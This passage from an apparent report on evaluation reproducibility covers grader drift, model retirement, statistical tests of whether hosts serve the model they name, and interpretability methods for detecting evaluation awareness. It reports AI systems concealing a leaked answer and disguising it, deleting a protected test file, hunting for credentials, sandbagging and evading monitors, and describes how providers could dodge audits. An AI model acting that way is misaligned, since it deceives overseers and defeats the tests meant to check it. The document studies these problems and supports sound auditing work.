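A score can change even if the model being tested stays the same. For years, researchers graded language models with Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates how toxic text is. Its developers retrained it from time to time and warned that scores might change without notice.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with Perspective. Perspective classed 21,744 prompts in one widely used collection as toxic when the collection's creators scored it in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023.

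They then regraded the saved outputs of 37 models in Stanford's HELM, which had been running for about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, some only because others had moved past them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Its score changed more than any other model's, but fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in the grader was enough to reorder them.

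This is cleaner evidence of drift than most studies provide, since the texts were identical and only the grader could have changed. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so a researcher who graded a new method and copied an older method's score from its paper would have made the new one look safer than it was. One method's published worst-case toxicity was 33.2 percent, but regrading it months after publication gave 23.6 percent.

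Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark operators keep a control set of texts, regrade it whenever they add a model, and regrade everything if the control scores have changed. This would also work for evaluations graded by a hosted language model, provided that the testers have saved the outputs and the grader is still available. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective, after which nobody outside the company will be able to grade a new model on the old scale.

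### Retirement and the preservation of weights

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code, three days later. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article written at the time, counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and called this an underestimate. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for a limited period, but did not make clear who would qualify. Most of the experiments in the summarization paper that Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat had used a Codex model and could no longer be reproduced.

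Notice periods are longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. However, OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots that shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. These snapshots include three of the four dated names in the fingerprint study. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and generally undertakes not to retire a model within a year of its release. A study that takes a year to finish and publish may describe a model that its readers can no longer test.

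When a provider retires or replaces a model, requests for the old name may fail or go to a different model. A request to a retired Anthropic model returns an error, and Google Cloud describes the same behavior for its retired models. On its separate Gemini service for developers, Google sends some requests to a successor instead. It released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026, and by 8 October it was routing requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash. Preview names that include a date can also be redirected. In May 2025, Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 at a newer version. The new model may even come from a different product line. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, since 1 December 2026.

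Redirection is convenient for a business because its software keeps working, but for an evaluator it is worse than an error. An old test script will still run and produce plausible scores, and unless the evaluator has read the release notes, they will record those scores under the wrong model's name.

A company can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retiring models restricts research on them, but said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's deprecation policy and Google Cloud's model lifecycle documentation do not mention keeping weights, although OpenAI says some customers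 may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Weights in a company's private storage are useful only to people the company allows to run them. Anthropic's staff could repeat an old safety test, or inspect an old model with methods invented since its release. An outside researcher whose finding on that model is in dispute could do neither without the company's agreement. Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access. The company says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it has not committed to offering similar access to every model.

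Old results also depended on more than the weights. To reproduce how a 2025 product behaved, Anthropic would need the weights plus the system prompt, filters and serving software from that time, but its commitment covers only the weights and a report on each model.

Four of the eight models in Sarkar's audit became unavailable from their host within ten weeks, but because their weights are open, anyone with the files and enough hardware can still run them. Download pages disappear too, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copy of the files and record where and when they got it.

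## Tests of whether a service runs the model it names

Even when a model's weights are public, most people send their requests to a company that hosts the model, because running a large one takes too much hardware. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that the official guide for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recommends at least 16 GPUs for long prompts. The host may have quantized the weights to save money, configured the software badly or passed some requests to a cheaper model. Conclusive proof requires the host's cooperation, but an outsider can look for statistical signs of such changes in the answers alone.

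### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

With an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights and use their answers as a reference. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the trusted copy gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The hypothesis to test is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every response y

The tester collects responses from both sources and uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The test compares how often different answers occur, so it works even if no two runs give the same text.

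Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It checks whether two responses from the same source resemble each other more than two responses from different sources do:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are responses from the trusted copy, z and z′ are responses from the service to the same prompt, E is an average, and k is a similarity score. Gao and colleagues scored similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token.

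Suppose the answer is one word, and the trusted copy returns "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service returns "yes" 60 percent of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the frequencies were equal. To see whether chance could produce 0.08, the tester can pool all the responses, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

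With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked copies in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for under a dollar per test, and 11 of them differed from Meta's weights. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

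*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported weaker results for the same test. The test detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, the rate expected by chance. Differences in inference software could also produce a large MMD for an unaltered model at a reputable provider.

### One response per prompt

Repeating each prompt ten times makes a test easy for a provider to spot. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and use prompts from real conversations. The tester generates 100 responses to each prompt on the trusted copy of the model, which takes only computing time.

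The trusted copy then scores every response. At each position it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. A response made of likely tokens gets a low score. The tester finds where the service's score for prompt i, sᵢ, falls among the m scores of the trusted copy's responses:

rᵢ = (number of trusted scores below sᵢ + Uᵢ × number equal to sᵢ) / m

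Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the two models are the same, rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With n = 100 prompts, the r values in ascending order should therefore lie near 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared departures from that pattern:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² means that the service's responses are too often unusual, or too often typical, for the named model.

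The rank test usually outperformed MMD with the same number of requests, but neither reliably detected 8-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The rank test was less affected by harmless formatting differences. Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of each response from Mistral 7B, and MMD flagged the service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19 percent. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21 percent.

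### Allowing for legitimate settings

A missing space is one of many differences that can exist between services running the same model. Honest hosts also choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, argue that a test should accept any of these legitimate configurations. They recalibrated MMD and the rank test to do so. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that sent 10 percent of its requests to the main substitute for each model.

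Their own method relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the named model gives to a token. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 1, the three tokens have surprisals of about 0.17, 2.17 and 3.17 at temperature 1. The average surprisal when the model chooses for itself, its entropy, is 0.52. If the service returns the second token, that is 1.65 more surprising than average. For a whole response, the score is

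z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t at temperature T, Hₜ is the entropy at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. A score above 3 means that the response is very unlike what the named model would write.

The tester finds the temperature at which the scores of all the responses sum as close to zero as possible. This corrects for settings that shift all the scores together. If a substitute model answers a tenth of the requests, a few responses will score high at any temperature, so the tester counts the scores above 3. To set the limit on this count, the tester runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds only 5 percent of the time, and uses the largest of these. For 200 responses, the limit was between five and eight.

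Across 26 real endpoints that appeared to run the model they named, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. Calibrating the test on a range of configurations helped limit false alarms. One model's developer, for example, applies a repetition-related penalty on its own service, and the test would have flagged that service 27 percent of the time if the calibration had not included penalties. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, the test detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time. Each test cost under 16 cents, not counting a few minutes of GPU time.

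But on longer answers, the test detected the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's platform, at most 7 percent of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights also passed the test when responses were short.

### Watching a closed model for changes

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can compare a service only with its own past outputs. They can find out whether the service has changed since an earlier test, but not whether it was running the named model at the time of that test. Detecting changes is still useful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

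Their method looks for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. If their logits differ by d, the probability of the leading token is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), ignoring all other tokens. At temperature 1, widening the gap from 0 to 0.05 raises that probability from 50 to 51 percent, too little to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50 to 99 percent. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an even split into the same answer almost every time. On an ordinary prompt with a clear favorite, the model gives the same token before and after the change, so the test doesn't detect it.

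Exact ties for the most likely next token should almost never occur, but Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variations in the arithmetic of busy servers. To find ties, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks each one with three new requests. A prompt with an even tie gets the same token all three times a quarter of the time, but all five prompts would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

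In tests on deliberately altered models, this method detected even a single step of further training fairly well. The researchers also watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of Mistral 7B with a newer 14-billion-weight model, but the other seven had no direct confirmation.

The method needs a very low temperature, which Anthropic's interface no longer lets users request. It also depends partly on the noise that batch-invariant kernels remove, although on a noise-free service a tester could compare two long greedy outputs instead.

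*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every service and collects evidence over time. Its fingerprint of an endpoint consists of 800 short responses, each converted into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the text). It compares each new fingerprint with the first using the energy distance, which resembles MMD but measures how far apart the vectors are.

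A monitor that ran an ordinary 5 percent significance test every few hours would raise a false alarm about once in 20 checks. Leshin and colleagues instead convert the results into e-values, which average at most 1 if the service hasn't changed and tend to grow if it has. Properly combined e-values have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change, however often the monitor checks. Evidence of a small difference can accumulate over many checks until it triggers an alarm. In validation tests, the monitor detected changes of model, software and precision at the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

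### How many requests a test needs

If a service sends only some requests to a substitute model, a tester may need many requests to detect the substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that estimates in advance how many requests are needed. IRIS asks the service for random digits or bits. Models are poor at producing random strings and deviate from randomness in different ways, so a classifier can learn which strings are typical of the named model. IRIS counts a response as a "tell" if it is unusual enough for that model to cross a set threshold.

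Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the probability that a response from the substitute is a tell. Each request then produces a tell with probability at least εq, so the chance that m requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than exp(−εqm). If δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, the required number of requests is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

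In one experiment, the named model was a small Qwen3 model in 16-bit precision and the substitute was a 4-bit copy. When asked for 16 random bits, the copy produced a tell 42 percent of the time. For a provider that sends a tenth of its traffic to the copy, and a 5 percent chance of a miss,

m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 72

The 95 percent interval for q ran from 0.27 to 0.52, which would put m anywhere from 58 to 111.

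The formula covers only missed substitutions, and it assumes that one tell is enough to flag a service. In this experiment, roughly 5 percent of honest responses crossed the threshold and would count as tells. At that rate, 72 requests to an honest service would have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one tell. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, fewer than 0.07 percent of honest responses could cross the threshold. Checking a threshold that strict with Zhang and colleagues' method would take more than 4,000 reference responses, and the stricter threshold would probably lower q as well.

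The tester could instead keep the threshold and count the responses it flags. An honest service would produce them 5 percent of the time and the diluted one 8.7 percent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 42). By the standard formula for proportions, distinguishing those rates takes about 500 requests, with a 5 percent risk of each kind of error. Seventy-two requests is therefore a best case for this small model. Larger models are easier to test. For example, with four billion weights, the 4-bit copy was detectable in every response.

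### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announced the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside the K2.6 model, users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Many came from incorrect decoding settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. It then noticed a large difference between a third-party service and its own on another benchmark. When it tested more providers, it found that such differences were widespread, even though the weights were public.

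The verifier consists of six checks:

- A preliminary check that the service enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the others.
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images.
- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the service prepares images correctly for the model.
- AIME 2025, a mathematics test whose long answers expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss.
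- A tool-calling test, which measures whether the model calls tools when it should and in a valid format.
- SWE-Bench, a full test of coding as an agent, which Moonshot has not released because it depends on a separate test environment.

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, far more computation than a statistical test of short responses requires. But it can reveal faults that the statistical test would miss, such as broken tool calls, and show which part needs fixing. Moonshot also works with the developers of inference software and gives hosts early access to new models, so they can find errors before users do.

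The announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it judges. But independent monitoring supports Moonshot's general complaint. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint for one version of Kimi K2, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint for the same model triggered an alarm.

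### Differences between hosts of other open models

A host can change a model's scores, as happened with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it 32 times on AIME 2025 at each of several hosts. Most had a median score of 93.3 percent, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0, Amazon 83.3 and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used the medium setting. Microsoft fixed it, and within days Azure's score matched the top hosts'. A user who saw only the answers could easily have blamed the model for Azure's low score, although the weights had not caused it.

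Quantization may affect some tasks more than others. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for the same model. It found that six faster or 8-bit versions averaged nine points lower on AIME 2025 than 13 full-precision ones. The paper gives the largest gap between endpoints on that test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its figures are only a rough guide.

Occasional faults may matter most for agents, because a long task gives the faults more chances to occur. Wu and colleagues tested seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models and found little relation between how far a version's text differed from a reference and its accuracy on a science exam. On Terminal-Bench, however, pronounced deviations in some runs were associated with a pass rate that fell as the agent's exposure to the model grew. Seven versions are too few to establish that the deviations caused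 the failures.

### What a detected difference means

A statistical test can show that two services behave differently, but not why. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open-weight model, including a pair in which both hosts advertised 8-bit weights. If nearly every pair of hosts differs, a detected difference is weak evidence of cheating.

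Less sensitive tests avoid some of these alarms. The rank test rarely flagged a model when Zhu and colleagues moved it from one type of GPU to another, but it also missed most 8-bit copies. Testers therefore have to choose between risking more false alarms and missing more changes. An evaluator reproducing a score may want to know about every change, but a customer accusing a host of fraud needs a test like API-TAIL, which allows for variation that occurs without fraud.

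All these tests are much weaker if a provider can recognize them. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider could keep a list of known test questions and send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could also train the cheaper model to imitate the expected answers. A provider could do the same with the public benchmarks in Moonshot's verifier. Ordinary user prompts are harder to recognize as tests, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

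Requests for random bits are easy to spot. A simple text classifier recognized all 13 obvious versions that Zhang and colleagues gave it, and three of four reworded ones. Asking for the bits inside a made-up line from a device log worked better. It got past a filter that looked for bare strings of bits and still identified the model. But a provider that recognized any request for randomness, however worded, could evade the test.

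## What evaluators learn from a model's internals

A model that refuses a dangerous request during a test may refuse such requests everywhere, or it may refuse because it recognizes the test. Rerunning the test can't show which, because the model's answers look the same in both cases. Evaluators who can examine or alter the model's internal computation can investigate in other ways, but most of these require far more access than a public service offers.

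### Token probabilities

An evaluator who wants more than the model's text can first ask for the probability the model gave to each token. In the earlier example, a model gave a dangerous reply 2 percent of the time, and an evaluator needed about 200 samples to be fairly sure of seeing it. With token probabilities, the evaluator can instead feed in the reply and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If the reply has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, its probability is 0.02, which takes one pass through the model to calculate. But the evaluator has to think of the reply beforehand, and the result covers only that exact wording.

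Probabilities also expose near-ties that greedy decoding hides, because a "no" at 51 percent produces the same text as a "no" at 99 percent.

### Probes

As a model processes text, it computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from such a vector. The simplest kind is linear:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length that the evaluator learns from labeled examples, and b is an offset that sets the threshold. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If s is above zero, the probe counts the property as present.

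An evaluator can find w quickly by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. Prompts that mention a test have an average of (4, 1, 3), and the same prompts without the mention have an average of (1, 1, −1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2 along this direction. The halfway point is 2.3, so the evaluator sets w = v and b = −2.3. A new prompt with activations (2, 5, 3) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 − 2.3 = 1.3, and the probe classifies it as a test.

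Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes trained to distinguish tests from ordinary use based on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also worked on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. The researchers then ran the probes on existing tests of deception and found that the model may recognize many of the prompts as tests. Evaluators could screen a test this way before relying on it.

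A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open models to distinguish real conversations from prompts in GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7. But GSM8K's arithmetic problems also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the probes may partly detect those differences rather than the model's recognition of a test.

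*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) partly answers this worry. When the researchers asked models whether a prompt came from a test, the models relied heavily on the prompt's format, and a neutral rewording left 13 of the 36 unable to tell. The same kind of rewording barely changed the probes' AUROC, so those probes were detecting more than surface format.

### Readings that don't start from a question

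A probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation by learning to break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes a model's activations in sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, learns to turn an activation vector into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards only an accurate rebuild and doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

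Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests of the 2026 model, gives an example of what such tools can add. An earlier version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. The written record does not show whether the broad query was deliberate. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, but features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the query was an accident.

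That inference depends on the autoencoder having a feature for whatever the model was planning. In another case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of the tokens, but no feature for graders was active. Anthropic suspects its autoencoders were too small to have learned one. If so, they could also miss an intention to cheat.

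### Steering

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, an evaluator can change it and watch the behavior. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If v has length 1, the evaluator can instead remove everything that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

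In the example, h is (2, 5, 3) and h · v is 3.6. With α = −2, the activations become (0.8, 5, 1.4), and the probe's score falls from 1.3 to −0.7. Removing the direction completely gives (−0.16, 5, 0.12), whose dot product with v is zero. The middle number stays 5 in both cases because v is zero there. In a real model many concepts overlap, so steering one usually disturbs others.

Steering results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe and risky code in a case where Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also made the search less frequent, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, while higher strengths made the model refuse instead. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing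 both the risky act and disapproval of it. An evaluator who tried only one strength in one direction could easily have misjudged the feature's role.

A null result can mislead too. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a single layer barely changed how well three models distinguished tests from ordinary use. Steering several layers at once in a model with eight billion weights changed its results on three tests. Steering in random directions had no effect, so the disturbance alone is unlikely to have caused the change.

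### Gradients and further training

Gradients let an evaluator estimate the effect of steering before trying it. Suppose the logit for refusing rises by 0.1, 0 and 0.3 for each unit increase in the example's three activations. Steering with α = −2 changes them by −1.2, 0 and −1.6, so the logit should fall by about 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.6. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but one backward pass computes the gradients for every activation at once, so an evaluator can use them to decide which experiments are worth running. Gradients also make it much faster to search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards, which is useful for testing but dangerous if misused.

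Evaluators who can train a model can test it for hidden abilities. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). To investigate, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, training it briefly on good answers. If its score then jumps on questions whose answers were not in the training examples, the model probably had that knowledge already. If the score doesn't improve, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because different examples might have worked. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so the new score shows what someone could bring out of the original model, not how the original behaves.

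Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for this kind of access, along with versions of models with fewer safeguards, because safety training may suppress a tendency without removing it. Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal hidden behavior. The researchers who probed Llama 3.3 70B also used their probes, with related autoencoder features, to uncover sandbagging on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

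### Unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is the main reason to inspect a model's internals, because the model may not mention it. Anthropic was already probing for and suppressing evaluation awareness in 2025, for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The Mythos Preview system card has more detailed measurements.

Anthropic ran automated audits that put the model through invented situations, such as a darknet shop whose customer wants to buy enriched uranium. It discarded transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. It applied the activation verbalizer just before each of the model's replies and graded the descriptions for signs that the model was aware of being tested. In the uranium case, the model declined and wrote about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's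 descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation.

Of the model's turns, 83.0 percent showed no awareness in either the text or the activations, 9.4 percent were ambiguous, and 7.6 percent showed awareness. Apollo Research reports that awareness was unspoken in 6.5 percent of all turns and stated in the text in 0.8 percent. The card's chart also has a category for turns with both signs, which probably accounts for the remaining 0.3 percentage points. Someone reading only the text would have missed about six of every seven turns that showed awareness.

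As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions by its own staff. The method flagged only seven for unspoken awareness, so it rarely raises false alarms on ordinary work. Anthropic cautions that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms.

The 7.6 percent figure depends on how strict the grader is and on the unit counted. The ambiguous group is larger than the group with clear signs, so a more lenient grader could have more than doubled the figure. Counting by conversation instead of by turn makes an even larger difference, with 28.7 percent of conversations showing some unspoken awareness. Anthropic also built a linear probe from averages, as in the example above, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic is more confident in the cases that both methods flagged.

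Internal readings and text disagreed even more in the open models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A judge model detected no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of outputs, and the correlation between its ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the judge's rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence how a model's output refers to being tested, even though the probe's score poorly predicts whether the output will mention it.

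### Whether awareness changes behavior

A model's awareness of being tested does no harm to an evaluation if the model would behave the same way without it. To check whether it would, Anthropic suppressed three directions in the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview. It derived them from paired prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each direction at every layer, with a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation size, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't produce strange output. For comparison, it also used directions from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

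Misbehavior rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperating with people who wanted to misuse the model, with smaller increases in following harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Stated awareness fell, so the steering had some of its intended effect, but it may have left much of the awareness in place. The experiment is good evidence that awareness made this model look somewhat safer, but weak evidence of the size of that effect.

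Apollo Research and OpenAI instead edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Evaluators can use this method without editing activations, but they must be able to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through an answer, which ordinary users cannot do.

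Evaluators can learn something even with black-box access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding a single line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent in one environment. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative. The experiment shows how the model responds when told it is being tested, but it can't show how often the model concludes this unprompted.

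### Measurements for newer models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for a later model, Mythos 5, also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers its analysis of model internals as part of how reliable the whole alignment assessment is. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so text alone may be a less dependable guide.

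Anthropic changed how it measures evaluation awareness for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

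cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. The objection is a fair one. If awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, readers need to know whether those choices would have been worse without it, and suppressing the awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would be one way to find out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures a related behavior that OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI stresses that it currently measures only what the model writes in its reasoning, and has warned that metagaming may not remain visible there. According to the card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade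 monitors. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

The headline figures count different things and cannot rank the models:

| Model | Unit and criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit turns with awareness, spoken or unspoken | 7.6% |
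| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit conversations with unspoken awareness | 28.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts where readings tied awareness to a choice | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's samples with awareness, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |

### The auditing game

Evaluators already know to look for evaluation awareness. It is harder to find a problem without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only an interface failed.

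The game is often cited as a demonstration of what white-box access can do, but it combined access to the model's internals with access to its training data. A team with the training data might find the objective by searching the documents, without examining any activations. Anthropic had some success with this approach when it tried to explain why certain misconduct by Mythos Preview had become more common during the later stages of training. It struggled to trace the change to particular internal features, but in some cases a simple text search of the training data turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behavior.

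Later evidence suggests that internals can also be enough by themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their verbalizer to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model in an automated benchmark. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. To separate the two kinds of access properly, a future game would need one team with only the weights and another with only the data and an interface.

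### Three audits with varying resources

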